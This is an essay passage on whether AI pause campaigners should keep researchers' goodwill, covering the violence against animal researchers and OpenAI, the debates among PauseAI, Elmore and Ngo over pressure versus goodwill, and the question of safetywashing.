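Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), studied vision in monkeys. Activists harassed him at home. In the summer of 2006, others left a firebomb meant for one of his colleagues on the doorstep of the colleague's elderly neighbour, but it failed to go off. That August, Ringach wrote to the activists that they had won and asked them to leave his family alone. He stopped experimenting on monkeys.

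The activists' intimidation ended one set of experiments but did not convince him. He stayed at UCLA and later defended animal research in public.

The attacks continued in 2007, when activists flooded the home of Edythe London, who studied addiction. A few months later a firebomb scorched her front door. She kept working and explained her research in the Los Angeles Times. In March 2009 someone burned the car of David Jentsch, a neuroscientist who also used monkeys. In response he founded a local version of Pro-Test, the Oxford movement in defence of animal research, and in April hundreds of people marched through the campus in support.

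By then the scientists had more protection than Ringach had in 2006, because the university had gone to court against the activists. They had also seen what happened when someone gave in. So the same campaign drove one scientist out of his research and led others to oppose it publicly, much as Cornell's surrender had strengthened the defence of animal research at New York University. Such cases are less typical than the attention they get suggests. In *Nature*'s 2011 poll, only about 4% of animal researchers said activists had made them change their work.

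Intimidation also drives out researchers according to how exposed they are, whatever they believe. A scientist with small children and a published address may give up first. Those who remain will tend to be the most determined or the best protected, and are unlikely to be the easiest to persuade.

### The threats against OpenAI

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a founder of Stop AI was threatening to go to the company's offices and kill people. He had allegedly assaulted another leader of the group earlier, during an internal dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence.

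On 10 April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The 20-year-old suspect is also accused of going to OpenAI's headquarters, trying to break the glass doors with a chair and threatening to burn the building down. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, traced his contact with the two groups. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years, none of which, according to PauseAI, explicitly called for violence. On Stop AI's forum he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. The organisers told him it would, and he stopped posting there.

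Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Stop AI added that it had removed both of its founders in 2025. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, said she had already expelled the same two men from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. These statements are probably sincere, since an attack like this would badly hurt a group that wants meetings with members of Congress. But an engineer who spent an afternoon locked in her office may still not care much about these expulsions.

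Experts disagree about how far the groups' message is to blame. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised the movement, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that ask for a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring their concerns could feed resentment. If Weiss-Blatt is right, campaigners have a reason to change how they speak. That wouldn't settle whether AI is dangerous, because a true warning can also frighten someone into a crime.

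Nobody has published a survey of how the two incidents affected OpenAI's staff. None of those who resigned publicly that year gave threats as the reason. In late July, three and a half months after the attack, about 350 OpenAI employees signed the statement on pacing, so the violence had not made it impossible for staff to talk about slowing down. Other employees may have kept quiet because they didn't want colleagues to connect them with the attacker. Some of those who signed anonymously may have been afraid of strangers rather than their managers.

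The effect on the campaigners is a little clearer. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that some members had become anxious about being linked to the attack. She thought this made peaceful protest more important, because it gives people an alternative to violence. But companies that have had a firebomb and a lockdown in six months will want more guards and fewer strangers near the door, so Ruth would have little chance of talking to the protester who used to write compilers.

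## Should campaigners try to keep researchers on their side?

People who want AI to be safer disagree about how much a campaign should care what researchers think of it. Some say it can't succeed without researchers, who do the safety work and advise governments. Others say that politicians respond to voters, and that deferring to researchers has kept the movement quiet. Still others want outsiders to apply pressure while insiders negotiate. These groups are often divided over whether technical safety work can succeed in time, though they argue a good deal about tone.

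### The case for goodwill

In 2023 Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, described two ways the AI safety community could develop. In one, it becomes the group that knows most about the newest models. The best young machine-learning researchers come because the interesting conversations happen there, and they learn the main ideas about alignment. When the public eventually demands regulation, many competent people who understand the risks are ready to work for the institutions that will write and enforce it.

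In the other scenario, the community comes to resemble the environmental movement. It reaches more people but alienates many of the most able people in the field. Some members hesitate to pay for ChatGPT because it feels like contributing to the problem. Campaigners obstruct useful safety research because it might also speed up AI, much as some environmentalists opposed nuclear power. The resulting laws are full of loopholes because the movement cared more about making a statement than about the details. Ngo admitted he was exaggerating, but said somebody had already called a friend of his, a machine-learning researcher, "worse than Hitler".

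Ngo also wanted slower progress and thought public advocacy for strong rules could be valuable, but he objected that a campaign for a pause might push the community towards the second future. Baum had made the related point in 2017 that researchers' attitudes can decide whether a rule works.

One critic replied that the two stories would be just as persuasive with their endings swapped. In the critic's version, the enthusiasts might make steady progress but too slowly, and draw more talent into capabilities work. The activists might build a coalition and get strong laws, as climate campaigners helped to get money for clean energy. Ngo granted the point about clean energy but thought that alignment research was harder to speed up with money and that people do better research when they enjoy it.

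His argument depends on the claim that a movement built around a pause repels strong researchers who would otherwise have done useful safety work. That claim would be wrong if safety teams kept attracting equally good people where campaigns were most visible, but nobody has published figures on this. The July 2026 staff statement is some evidence against him, since it drew wide support after three years of campaigning, though its supporters were asking for less than a pause.

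### The case for public pressure

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, argued in 2023 that the safety community was playing only the "inside game" of working within companies and governments, and neglecting the "outside game" of putting pressure on them. That approach made sense while most people dismissed AI risk as science fiction. But after the letter of March 2023, polls found that 51% to 61% of American adults supported a pause.

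Elmore also thought the inside game sent a confusing message, because most people don't expect somebody who fears a technology to help build it. She later criticized the motives behind the habit of deference, writing in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* (Elmore, 2025) that effective altruists mostly dismissed a pause because they feared for their reputation with the industry and their access to it.

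Some evidence supports the claim that insiders kept quiet. A former OpenAI researcher recalled a vague fear of speaking publicly while working there, even when leaving would have been no great loss. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes an earlier survey in which 17 prominent safety experts named the field's mistakes, and being "too insular" was among the main complaints. Ngo, one of the 17, said the field had put too much into fundraising and back-room deals and too little into its public image, so he wasn't defending the inside game as it stood.

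PauseAI's case is about politicians. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026), Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes imagine an expert giving an excellent briefing to a member of the European Parliament. The politician believes it but does nothing, because acting would mean fighting a powerful industry and none of her voters have asked for that. They say that in February 2026 a real member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with them but asked for more public support.

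In the comments on that post, an Australian volunteer recalled a politician's staffer saying that no constituent had ever raised AI, although polls showed widespread concern. Another volunteer, a maths teacher with no connections, found that writing to politicians and meeting them gradually changed their thinking. These accounts support contacting politicians, but they also suggest that one polite person can get a hearing without a mass movement.

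Readers also objected that the US government had recently imposed a one-off ban, the "Fable ban", without any such movement behind it. Fournes, a former AI engineer who heads PauseAI, conceded that politicians sometimes act without a constituency, but argued that they won't agree to a lasting international pause without one, because a pause would restrict both a rich industry and governments that want to lead in AI. He added that when a president acts overnight, a later one can reverse the decision just as quickly.

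A durable treaty that governments reached without a mass movement would refute the narrower claim. PauseAI admits that earlier international moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, came about this way. It answers that far more money and power depend on AI than ever depended on cloning.

Anton Leicht, who worried about guilt by association with protesters, also fears that a popular movement would drop extinction risk in favour of issues that attract more supporters. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whichever organised groups take part will shape the law.

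A related worry is that outsiders will take over the movement. One commenter on PauseAI's post cited the Interstate Commerce Commission, a US agency meant to protect the public from the railroads that arguably helped them suppress competition. AI companies could similarly set up a sham safety body, get it a say in which research may continue, and exempt their own. PauseAI hopes to prevent this with a precise demand and well-trained members. A volunteer who had worked on climate campaigns had already noticed the same danger in a proposal for ethical investment guidelines. But campaigners would also need people who understand how companies train models to tell a real pause from a fake one, so even a mass movement needs some researchers on its side.

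Events in September 2026 support the same conclusion. The public campaign got its best opening up to then when a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic. Fournes urged supporters to drop everything and contact journalists and politicians, because this was the kind of chance they had dreamed of.

### Would a study of backlash settle the argument?

Elmore believes that meaningful technical safety work will begin only after companies stop making AI more capable. Ngo thinks nobody is in a position to say that alignment is the harder problem, and points out that people have often underestimated how fast scientific knowledge would grow. This difference can lead to opposite strategies even if both sides agree about how researchers react to protest.

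Suppose two campaigners agree that a loud campaign would raise the chance of a global pause from 5% to 8%. They also agree that it would annoy researchers and so cut the chance that safety work succeeds by a tenth. They assume that things go well if there is a pause or if safety work succeeds without one. They disagree only about how likely safety work is to succeed:

| | Safety work succeeds, without and with the campaign | Things go well without the campaign | Things go well with it |
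|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 60%, 54% | 62% | 58% |
| Pessimist | 5%, 4.5% | 10% | 12% |

The optimist should oppose the campaign and the pessimist should support it. Better evidence about backlash could change the optimist's mind, because she too would gain from the campaign if it did no harm to safety work. Such evidence would hardly matter to the pessimist, because he would still gain slightly even if the campaign halved the chance that safety work succeeds.

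The pessimist does have another reason to care what researchers think. If the campaign offends researchers and they advise governments against a pause, the chance of a pause may never rise to 8%, and the campaign would then have gained him nothing.

A commenter on Elmore's 2025 post similarly thought people mostly disagreed about how the public would receive a pause movement, how much useful safety work companies allow, and how likely a catastrophe is. Elmore replied that the disagreement had a deeper cause, which was that people who had trained for technical safety work, the highest-status job in their community, could hardly consider any other approach. She may be right about some of them, but that wouldn't show that their research will fail.

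Evidence about the research itself is more useful. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe supports the pessimist. The optimist would have a stronger case if a method kept working on each new generation of models and outside experts had tried hard to break it.

### Can outsiders press while insiders negotiate?

PauseAI's answer to the choice between pressure and goodwill is to divide the work, following the activist Bill Moyer, who thought that lasting movements need people in four roles. Citizens show that the concern is normal, organisers bring them together, reformers work inside institutions, and rebels force the subject onto the agenda. PauseAI sees itself as an organiser and leaves most policy drafting to others.

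Elmore gave an example from animal welfare, where the Humane League campaigned against the meat company Tyson Foods while the Good Food Institute praised Tyson for investing in a start-up that grows meat from cells. Neither group had to do the other's job. Experiments on the radical flank effect give some support for dividing the work this way, at least for influencing bystanders.

The arrangement may explain why some famous supporters of restraint stay away from PauseAI. When a reader asked why PauseAI's statement had attracted so much less support than the Future of Life Institute's, Fournes first blamed a lack of money. The institute spent $17 million in 2024, while PauseAI had raised about $600,000 since 2023. He then said that people like Yoshua Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI's advocacy to protect a middle position.

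This is Fournes's account, not Bengio's, and it gives a flattering reason for the list of names being short. But it is plausible. Bengio signed both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence, so he evidently doesn't mind such demands, and any distance he keeps is from the group itself. He may be more useful to PauseAI that way, since a minister who would never meet the group might listen to him.

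The division of labour works only if the insiders can turn a crude demand into good policy. A safety researcher in a 2023 debate on pausing doubted that they could. The researcher accepted that a "good cop" can use the pressure a "bad cop" creates, but only where the right policy is fairly obvious. In this case, the researcher expected the public to ask for a simple halt, and the good cop would have to persuade people to accept something more complicated, such as a pause that starts when a model fails certain tests. The strategy would look mistaken if politicians under pressure kept choosing the simple halt, or if insiders were refused meetings after each protest.

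### When everyone gets the blame

Keeping a distance from another group also depends on other people noticing it. PauseAI and PauseAI US have separate leaders, and da Rui and Fournes said their 2026 post was only about PauseAI. A reader replied that each group's actions would affect the other's reputation whatever the groups said, unless one of them changed its name.

PauseAI soon reached a similar conclusion, and in late summer 2026 it withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership over attacks on people's character. Members of the forum LessWrong argued about the decision under the heading *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. One member had hesitated to join the British branch because, from outside, Elmore's hostility seemed to be PauseAI's policy, and another had disliked PauseAI for about a year because of the American group. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds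 It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, said that in PauseAI's place he would be frantic to cut ties and would probably rename his own group.

Similar names can mislead even people who follow the subject. In the discussion of Elmore's 2025 post, a commenter mistakenly criticised PauseAI after Stop AI protesters interrupted a talk with the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism and shouted about murder. Elmore complained that Stop AI's founders had more or less stolen her group's name after she threw them out.

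Violence makes people even less careful about such distinctions. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, some commentators called the suspect a "PauseAI activist", according to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). The headline on Goldman's article said that PauseAI and Stop AI were both "facing questions".

People who share an employer can have the same problem. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind feared that if one colleague caused bad publicity, senior managers would start to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers. The researcher thought this had already happened to some extent. Bengio is better protected than a little-known engineer like Ruth, because he has his own reputation and works for neither PauseAI nor an AI company.

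### Should campaigners blame company staff personally?

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at a grant-making organisation, announced that he was joining Anthropic. He wrote that the technology such companies were building had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Elmore called him a "sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry* (2025), the introduction to an interview with her. The interviewer had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith but found her bluntness clarifying.

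Elmore thinks that polite criticism is too easy to ignore in an emergency, and that an angry confrontation may start somebody thinking. On her blog in June 2026, she wrote that to hesitate "would be to sell out the entire world for their comfort". She also says that naming people brings in donations and volunteers. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, the podcast host Liron Shapira objected to her habit of psychoanalysing people but credited her with raising uncomfortable truths.

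Blame could also work by deterring others, even if it doesn't change the mind of the person blamed. If the next researcher with an offer from Anthropic turns it down because she saw what happened to Carlsmith, the campaign has kept her out of the company. But this could produce another selection effect, because worried researchers will be more likely to decline.

PauseAI rejects personal attacks on principle. Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* calls them unethical and says that the group's chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers used to work in the AI industry. People who oppose the campaign now may therefore join it later. In the message about PauseAI US, the group went further and called attacks on character incompatible with its commitment to non-violence.

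Even some of Elmore's critics thought this went too far, because people have to be able to discuss whether the head of an AI company is trustworthy. By one commenter's account, Ngo thought PauseAI was becoming too conciliatory to admit that anyone was acting in bad faith. So someone can want researchers' goodwill and still defend judgments of character. Another commenter suggested that organisations stick to facts anyone can check, such as a company breaking a promise, and leave judgments of character to individuals.

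The most heated argument was about punishment. According to a commenter, Elmore had called for a "Nuremberg Trial" of all AI company employees, including safety researchers. Her defenders replied that a fair trial is the civilised alternative to violence and that endangering everyone may already be a crime. Opponents answered that the phrase suggests punishing people under laws that didn't exist when they acted, and that people fight hardest when they have no way to retreat. Safety researchers are also unlikely to write papers that PauseAI can show to politicians if they expect to be put on trial when PauseAI wins.

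The evidence on either side is anecdotal. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, Elmore told effective altruists that they should be ashamed of their complicity and that she was writing them off. A reader who had given PauseAI $30,000 thought it unwise to write off people like themselves. Another cited a survey of the forum's users in which 60% wanted a pause now, a pause after some trigger, or no AGI ever, and only 5% wanted to speed AI up. On the other hand, a commenter on Elmore's 2025 post believed her tone attracts people disillusioned with effective altruism.

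All of these people were possible recruits to the campaign, not engineers who left or became more determined to stay after Elmore named them. Somebody could test her approach by comparing how many researchers left within a year of campaigners criticising them by name with how many similar, unnamed colleagues left over the same period. If the two groups left at the same rate, and job applications hadn't fallen either, her case would be weak. The experiments on people who feel morally judged suggest that many of those named would become defensive.

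A campaign that wants people to leave AI companies also has to help them find somewhere else to go. In her post, Elmore tells AI company staff that they can't be her friends but can always contact her if they need help leaving. In the discussion of *What the pro-democracy movement knows about quitting*, a participant noted that most people who broke with governments that were eroding democracy risked their careers and relationships, not prison. AI company staff face similar losses, so an offer of help could matter to them, but it is harder to accept from someone who has just insulted them.

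### Does pressure improve safety or only its image?

The researcher who doubted the "good cop" strategy had a more serious objection, which was that public pressure would push companies toward safety work that looks good to voters but may not reduce the danger. In the worst case, companies would replace their safety teams with compliance and publicity departments. Alignment research is especially vulnerable because the best of it is technical and hard to explain. A manager might respond to a protest by moving two people from a study of deceptive models to writing an attractive safety report.

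Governments could make the same mistake. If the public turned against reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, politicians might burden it with rules, and companies might switch to methods that are harder to control. The researcher believed the best alignment work happens inside the leading companies, and thought this danger alone made public pressure for a pause a bad idea. Somebody who shares Elmore's low opinion of that work has much less reason to worry about this danger.

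Elmore, by contrast, expects pressure to make companies more willing to be evaluated. In 2023 outside evaluators had to worry that companies would refuse them access to their models. She argued that with enough public distrust, companies would beg to be evaluated to relieve pressure from the government and the public. Complaints about safetywashing also suggest that companies care about their image even when nobody is protesting, so campaigners' silence wouldn't remove the incentive to protect it.

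Researchers' support probably depends partly on what campaigners ask for. In June 2025 PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, saying the company had broken its safety commitments. British parliamentarians have also called on the company to honour them, in a letter on PauseAI's website. Outsiders can check whether a company has kept a published promise more easily than whether it has become "safer". But the company could still keep its promise by publishing a report with very little information in it.

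If pressure only makes a company look safer, the company would probably publish more reports and advertisements after a protest without giving safety research more staff or computing power, or outside evaluators earlier access. If pressure makes the company's models safer, independent tests should find fewer serious faults in its next models than in those of similar companies that faced no protest. Experts could also rate the company's safety research from before and after the protest without knowing which was which. Most people qualified to do this are AI researchers, so campaigners would need enough of them to be willing to help.
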